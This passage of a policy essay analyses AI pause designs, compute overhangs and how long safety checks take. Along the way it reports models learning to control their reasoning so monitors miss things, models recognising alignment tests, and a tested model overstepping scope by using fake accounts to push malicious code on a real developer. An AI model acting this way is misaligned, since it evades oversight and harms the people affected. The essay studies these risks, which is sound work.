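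The type of plateau tends to match the type of jump that follows, but not always. A new training recipe can greatly reduce the compute needed without changing the kind of model it produces, as Magic's fiftyfold reduction shows. And the backlog that builds up during a chip shortage might include a neuralese design that needs only a large enough cluster.

Readable reasoning is also becoming less dependable even without any change of method. In an experiment published in April 2026, METR gave four reasoning models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about how to write their reasoning. On tasks unlike those in the training, the models' average success rate at controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but a model that can control what it writes can also leave out what a monitor is looking for. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*,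 Anthropic's August report discloses that the company exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training "quite a lot". A model whose reasoning affects its grade may learn to write what the grader rewards.

### Tests that models recognise

Behavioural tests don't require reading a model's reasoning, but they work only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. In November 2026 METR published a study in which AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

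This makes good results hard to interpret, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two possible explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being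 tested.

If models do better on alignment tests because of their training, a similar successor may show the same improvement. If they do better because they recognise the tests, the improvement may vanish in real use, and a more capable successor will probably recognise tests even better. Researchers would need time to build more realistic tests and find out which explanation is right. A plateau caused by a lack of either ideas or chips could provide that time, since the models already exist.

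### How long checks take now

The dates on published reviews give a rough idea of how long checks take. On 12 March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report was dated 29 days earlier, and Anthropic had sent a revised version in the meantime. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had a one-month assessment window. Anthropic published its alignment assessment of the UK incident 80 days after the institute had reported it.

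METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report took longer, counting from 15 July, the date of the models they covered. METR published its review of the section on automated research after 113 days, and its verdict on misalignment after 97 days, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). By then, a developer making the jump in the worked example would have completed most or all of a normal year's progress. These periods include time for writing and negotiating what to publish, so a team that only had to advise a regulator could finish sooner. But the 97-day review was fairly light, based solely on Anthropic's internal report.

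Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An assurance based on limited capability can stay valid throughout a plateau, but it stops being valid as soon as capability jumps. Evidence about the models' aims is more likely to hold after a jump, but METR found that evidence weak.

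### A compulsory wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to guarantee some time for checks. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a general power to control the pace of progress, and speed limits on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limits, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

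A wait of fixed length slows progress most when progress is fastest. Suppose the 12-month advance in the worked example consists of three generations of models, and work on each has to wait for the one before. By the square-root rule, the jump takes 3.6 months without a wait. Three waits of 60 to 90 days would stretch it to between 9.5 and 12.5 months, close to the original 12, while three waits of 14 days would stretch it to only about five. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

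The longer wait would have been enough for METR's review of the sabotage report and, at 90 days, for Anthropic's assessment of the UK incident. It would have been too short for either of METR's reviews of the August report. Evaluators could shorten their work by preparing tests during a plateau and starting on early versions of a model during training, as long as the developer gave them access.

In Gan's scenario, letting a company use only older models for its research can increase the danger, because such a rule slows development most near the end, when operating the newest models is most dangerous. If the lag is as long as 21 months and safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. A wait of two or three months would do much less harm. Keeping the new model out of general use until the checks were finished would also reduce the harm,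 but a rule about research alone doesn't require that.

Some faults would also escape a 90-day check. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the company didn't find it until August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 test records had missed a set of records, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious. Researchers could do this kind of work on existing models at any point in a plateau and use the faults they found to decide what to look for first in a similar successor.

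## Choosing which input to hold back in a deliberate pause

A government that deliberately pauses AI development has to choose which input to restrict, and that choice determines what builds up during the pause. If it restricts new methods while factories keep making chips, the pause will resemble a software-limited plateau, and anyone who breaks the rules will have a lot of hardware to use. If it stops the number of chips from growing, the pause will resemble a hardware-limited plateau, and the main risk will come from people improving methods on the chips they already have.

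### Plan A

The most detailed proposal so far would hold back methods. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, and they delay its arrival until 2040. The project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict that governments will follow it. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who announced the scenario, put the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments do nothing.

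Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit. They could find 98.5% of existing chips, by the project's estimate. Companies keep training models in these data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the models reach the level of top human experts, and the countries stop raising the ceiling. Researchers then use these models, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) dates this pause from 2035 to 2040.

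The restraint on software begins earlier, around 2030. According to Davidson's essay for Forethought, companies may still look for new methods but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has a lot of detail on making compute visible but no real decision procedures. This gap matters more for methods than for chips, which inspectors can count, because somebody has to judge whether a new training technique is dangerous, and companies and governments will disagree.

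Meanwhile, the world's stock of chips grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040, according to figures Davidson quotes from the scenario's supplement on compute. So capability keeps rising until the mid-2030s, mainly through larger models, and the plateau itself lasts about five years.

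The project has political as well as technical reasons for letting chips multiply. The political worry is that an agreement under which nothing improves would fall apart. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. In the scenario, AI produces such rapid economic growth that the government can pay everyone a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. There are also technical limits on how long a pause can last. A government that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips could eventually start its own intelligence explosion, though by the project's calculations this would take more than a decade. And as chips and methods improve, smaller and smaller groups could train a dangerous model.

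### A breakdown with more chips

Davidson objects that the plan stops just short of an intelligence explosion and then accumulates the hardware that would make one much faster. The world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. At the project's own rate of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute, an explosion that began after a breakdown in 2033 would go 25 times as fast, and one in 2040 about 600 times as fast. The table applies this rate, and Gan's more cautious square-root rule, to an explosion that would have taken a year on 2030 chips.

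| Year of breakdown | Compute compared with 2030 | At five times faster per tenfold compute | By the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | two weeks | five weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | four days |

The 2040 figures are very sensitive to the growth rates. The speed-up would be about 240-fold at the low end of the range Davidson quotes and about 1,600-fold at the high end. An explosion that takes hours is also hard to believe. A reader commenting on a copy of the Forethought essay doubts that researchers could immediately get around every step that takes a fixed amount of time. But Davidson's objection doesn't depend on the extreme figures, because even five weeks is less than half the time METR needed to assess Anthropic.

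More chips would also allow more groups to start an explosion. During the 2030s a growing number of companies and countries would own enough hardware, and all of them would have access to the published methods that the consortium had banned. A country that broke the agreement could apply every banned method at once. Plan A would therefore build up a software overhang along with the hardware overhang. Davidson expects this to make the pause unstable, because a government that feared a secret project elsewhere would be tempted to start its own first.

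How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an intelligence explosion was coming anyway and was 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan could supply the missing chips and cause the explosion it was meant to control. People who expect experiments to limit AI research therefore have more reason to worry about Plan A than people who expect an explosion on existing hardware.

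### Whether each side would destroy the other's data centres

Plan A would let each side disable the other's data centres as a safeguard. The United States would build nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would work only while they received encrypted messages from China. China would build in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If one side broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the buildings. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that the data centres would be in third countries so that an attack would kill no one and would not start a world war.

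The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. Plan A goes further, since each government would deliberately put its own data centres within the other's reach.

First, Davidson doubts that either side could detect a violation quickly and reliably enough. An explosion might be over within days, or the cheating country might copy its new models and methods to a safe place just before losing its data centres. It could also set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against such work, but admits this is tricky because the people who strengthen the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses.

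The second doubt is whether the destruction would be fast enough. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shut-off mechanism in its chips and have troops ready to fly in and defend the data centres. Banning its military from anywhere near the host country would help. If a third AI power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then destroy all of Europe's compute on its own, and China and Europe together could start an intelligence explosion that the United States was unable to stop.

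Davidson worries most that a government able to carry out the threat would choose not to. Under nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't attack because it expects retaliation. The same fear would discourage the victim of cheating from destroying the cheater's data centres, since it would lose its own in return. Destroying data centres alone would also achieve little, because the cheater could soon rebuild them with its factories and robots. The victim would have to destroy those too, and by the late 2030s they would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

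China would have a further reason to hold back. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's active compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country keeps a reserve that the other can't destroy, roughly equal to the compute it had before the agreement. The United States holds 80% of these reserves and China holds 8%. If both sides destroyed everything within reach, China would go from a little more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it.

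Davidson mentions having highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation as one possible fix. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck most of the world economy. It would also require trusting AI systems with that decision during a pause meant to find out whether they can be trusted.

Davidson raised this problem when commenting on a draft of *Plan A*. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan answers it in a supplement and with the safeguard itself. If both sides carried out the threat, only the reserves would survive, so the world would return to roughly the amount of compute it had before the agreement. This is a good answer if the safeguard works. A reader of the Forethought essay thinks good enough verification of compute would solve most of Davidson's difficulties. It would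 help with detection, but it wouldn't make a president more willing to destroy the country's own economy. The arrangement may never start, because it needs countries willing to host the data centres. Mowshowitz quotes one critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because Canada is a soft target.

### Freezing chips instead

The alternative is to ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories, and let capability rise slowly through better methods. If the ban broke down, an intelligence explosion would have only the chips that existed when the ban began. Even if every government lifted the ban on the same day, a new leading-edge chip factory would take several years to build. Developers would also adopt new methods as officials approved them, so fewer unused methods would accumulate, although a cheater could still use any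 method that officials held back.

Davidson's main argument for this design is that it is easier to reverse. Governments don't yet know whether they could detect and punish violations fast enough or find every hidden project. If they begin with a freeze and the new methods turn out to be hard to make safe, they can allow more chips, though building them will take a while. If they begin by multiplying chips and the safeguard doesn't work, they have to persuade people to destroy enormously valuable data centres and factories.

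The argument is a good one for chips, but methods are not reversible in the same way. Once a hidden project has copied a better training method, no government can take it back. A freeze during which progress comes from better methods will keep producing methods worth copying.

Hidden projects would also matter more under a freeze. Suppose a country hides 1.5% of its chips when the agreement begins. If the open stock grows a hundredfold by 2033, as in Plan A, the hidden chips will equal only about 0.015% of it. Under a freeze, the proportion stays at 1.5%, and every leaked method makes those chips more useful. The project estimates that a hidden explosion would take more than a decade, but that estimate assumes governments restrain methods, so it could take less time under a freeze.

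Davidson suggests three ways to limit leaks. Companies could improve their security. Governments could favour methods that work well only at large scale, which would be of little use to a small hidden cluster. Companies could also design their methods and chips together, so that the methods run very inefficiently on other chips. The second idea looks promising, because experiments suggest that much of past algorithmic progress depended on scale. But a method that needs little compute would help a hidden project most, and nobody can ensure that researchers won't find one.

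The other drawback is that, without more chips, developers may have to turn to designs that reason in neuralese, which would make alignment harder. Davidson replies that people will have to learn to align such systems eventually. Plan A would give them very capable models with readable reasoning to help, while a freeze would give them weaker models but would be easier to maintain.

A freeze might be harder to negotiate. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would accept Plan A partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. A freeze at the scenario's pre-agreement shares would preserve a ten-to-one American lead in compute. Davidson worries that Plan A would strengthen China too much. If the agreement then collapsed and neither country destroyed the other's data centres, China might win the race that followed and put the world under one dictator. Davidson still thinks Plan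 A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

Davidson leans towards starting with a freeze but is not sure which design is safer, and has the impression that the project isn't sure either. The reader who wanted better verification thought slow progress through software was clearly the worse choice. The comparison is uneven because the project has worked out one design year by year and nobody has done the same for the other. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, invites others to write competing scenarios in similar depth, since a plan's difficulties tend to appear only when someone works it out concretely.

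### How long two rivals can keep a pause

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how growing compute affects an agreement to pause. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research, and their compute doubles every six months. The follower could cheat by continuing development in secret. At the start of the pause it would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

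This response window shrinks even though neither country's models improve. After a year of pause, the follower has four times the compute, so it could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7 months.

Each country then has to decide whether to cooperate. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what a cheater gets if the other country finds out in time. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal an existing violation, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating is no better than cooperating if

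(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore calls for more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months, and the follower's window falls below that after 18.9 months of pause.

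If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough, and cooperation lasts at least until month 31.8. The calculation stops there because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and from then on the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't agree on a pause at all. Other changes to the example also move the date:

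| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | month 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to respond | month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and does not present these dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last. An open race also remains a stable outcome in the model, so the two countries might never pause. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, since it depends only on extra compute speeding up a secret programme and on monitoring being costly.

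Deterrence in this model is also fairly weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater has only a 32% chance of being caught in time, which is just enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut that chance to one in ten at the start of the pause, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for.

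Plan A would make some of this harder because it calls for publishing all AI research and letting China nearly catch up in compute, and in Gan's model the window is shorter between countries that are more alike. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost an agreement could not begin. If the two are also equal in capability, and a cheater needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation lasts 12.4 months.

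The plan is easier than Gan's example in one respect, because compute grows more slowly during the pause. At 1.6-fold a year, the middle of the range for 2034 to 2040, the same formula for equal countries gives about 32 months, a little over half of the planned five years. But this figure assumes Gan's starting window of 12 months, and the window could be far shorter from the first day because the world would have about a thousand times as much compute by 2035 as in 2030. This difference largely explains why Gan counts the time to respond in months and Davidson in days. Under a chip freeze, there would be no new compute to shrink the window, though leaked methods could shorten it in much the same way.

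In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating resumes its own development, which is a milder response than destroying data centres. A government would be more likely to carry out a threat to resume, but this still depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of the takeoff scenario, in which a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

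One country could also begin alone. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress. In Gan's model, the leader could pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it, or about 15 months if better security halved the rate at which the follower copied the leader's methods.

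### When a cap on training leads to catching up

Davidson and Gan both assume that developers could use the accumulated compute well after a breakdown. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman gives two conditions that must hold for rapid progress to follow a policy that limits training compute. First, the policy must end suddenly, or developers must find a way to evade it. Second, progress must be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the policy, rather than resuming at its old pace from where it stopped.

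A cap could end suddenly if it expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a shock such as an unexpected advance by a rival. A cap would not meet the first condition if officials lifted it in stages, or if developers could not evade it and governments never lifted it.

The second condition is harder to judge. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, developers need more than chips to catch up. They also learn from each run how to manage the next, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if they had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. And a pause deprives them of other things that help progress, such as revenue, investment, and AI tools for research. Stein-Perlman concludes that developers would partly catch up after a pause, but doesn't know by how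 much. Heninger found no clear case of catching up in other technologies, which suggests that full recovery is not the normal outcome.

Plan A meets the second condition better than an ordinary cap would. Its developers stay in practice by training larger models until 2035, and during the pause they have top-level AI systems to help them and a public list of banned methods to try. That leaves the first condition, whether the agreement would end suddenly. A sudden end would do less harm under a chip freeze, because developers would still have to wait for factories before they could train much larger models.

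Stein-Perlman advises governments that set a ceiling on training to plan for its end from the beginning, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of large runs. Plan A follows this advice until 2035, then holds the ceiling still for five years while chips keep accumulating. It would be safer to slow chip production during those years too, since researchers don't need ever more hardware to study existing models.
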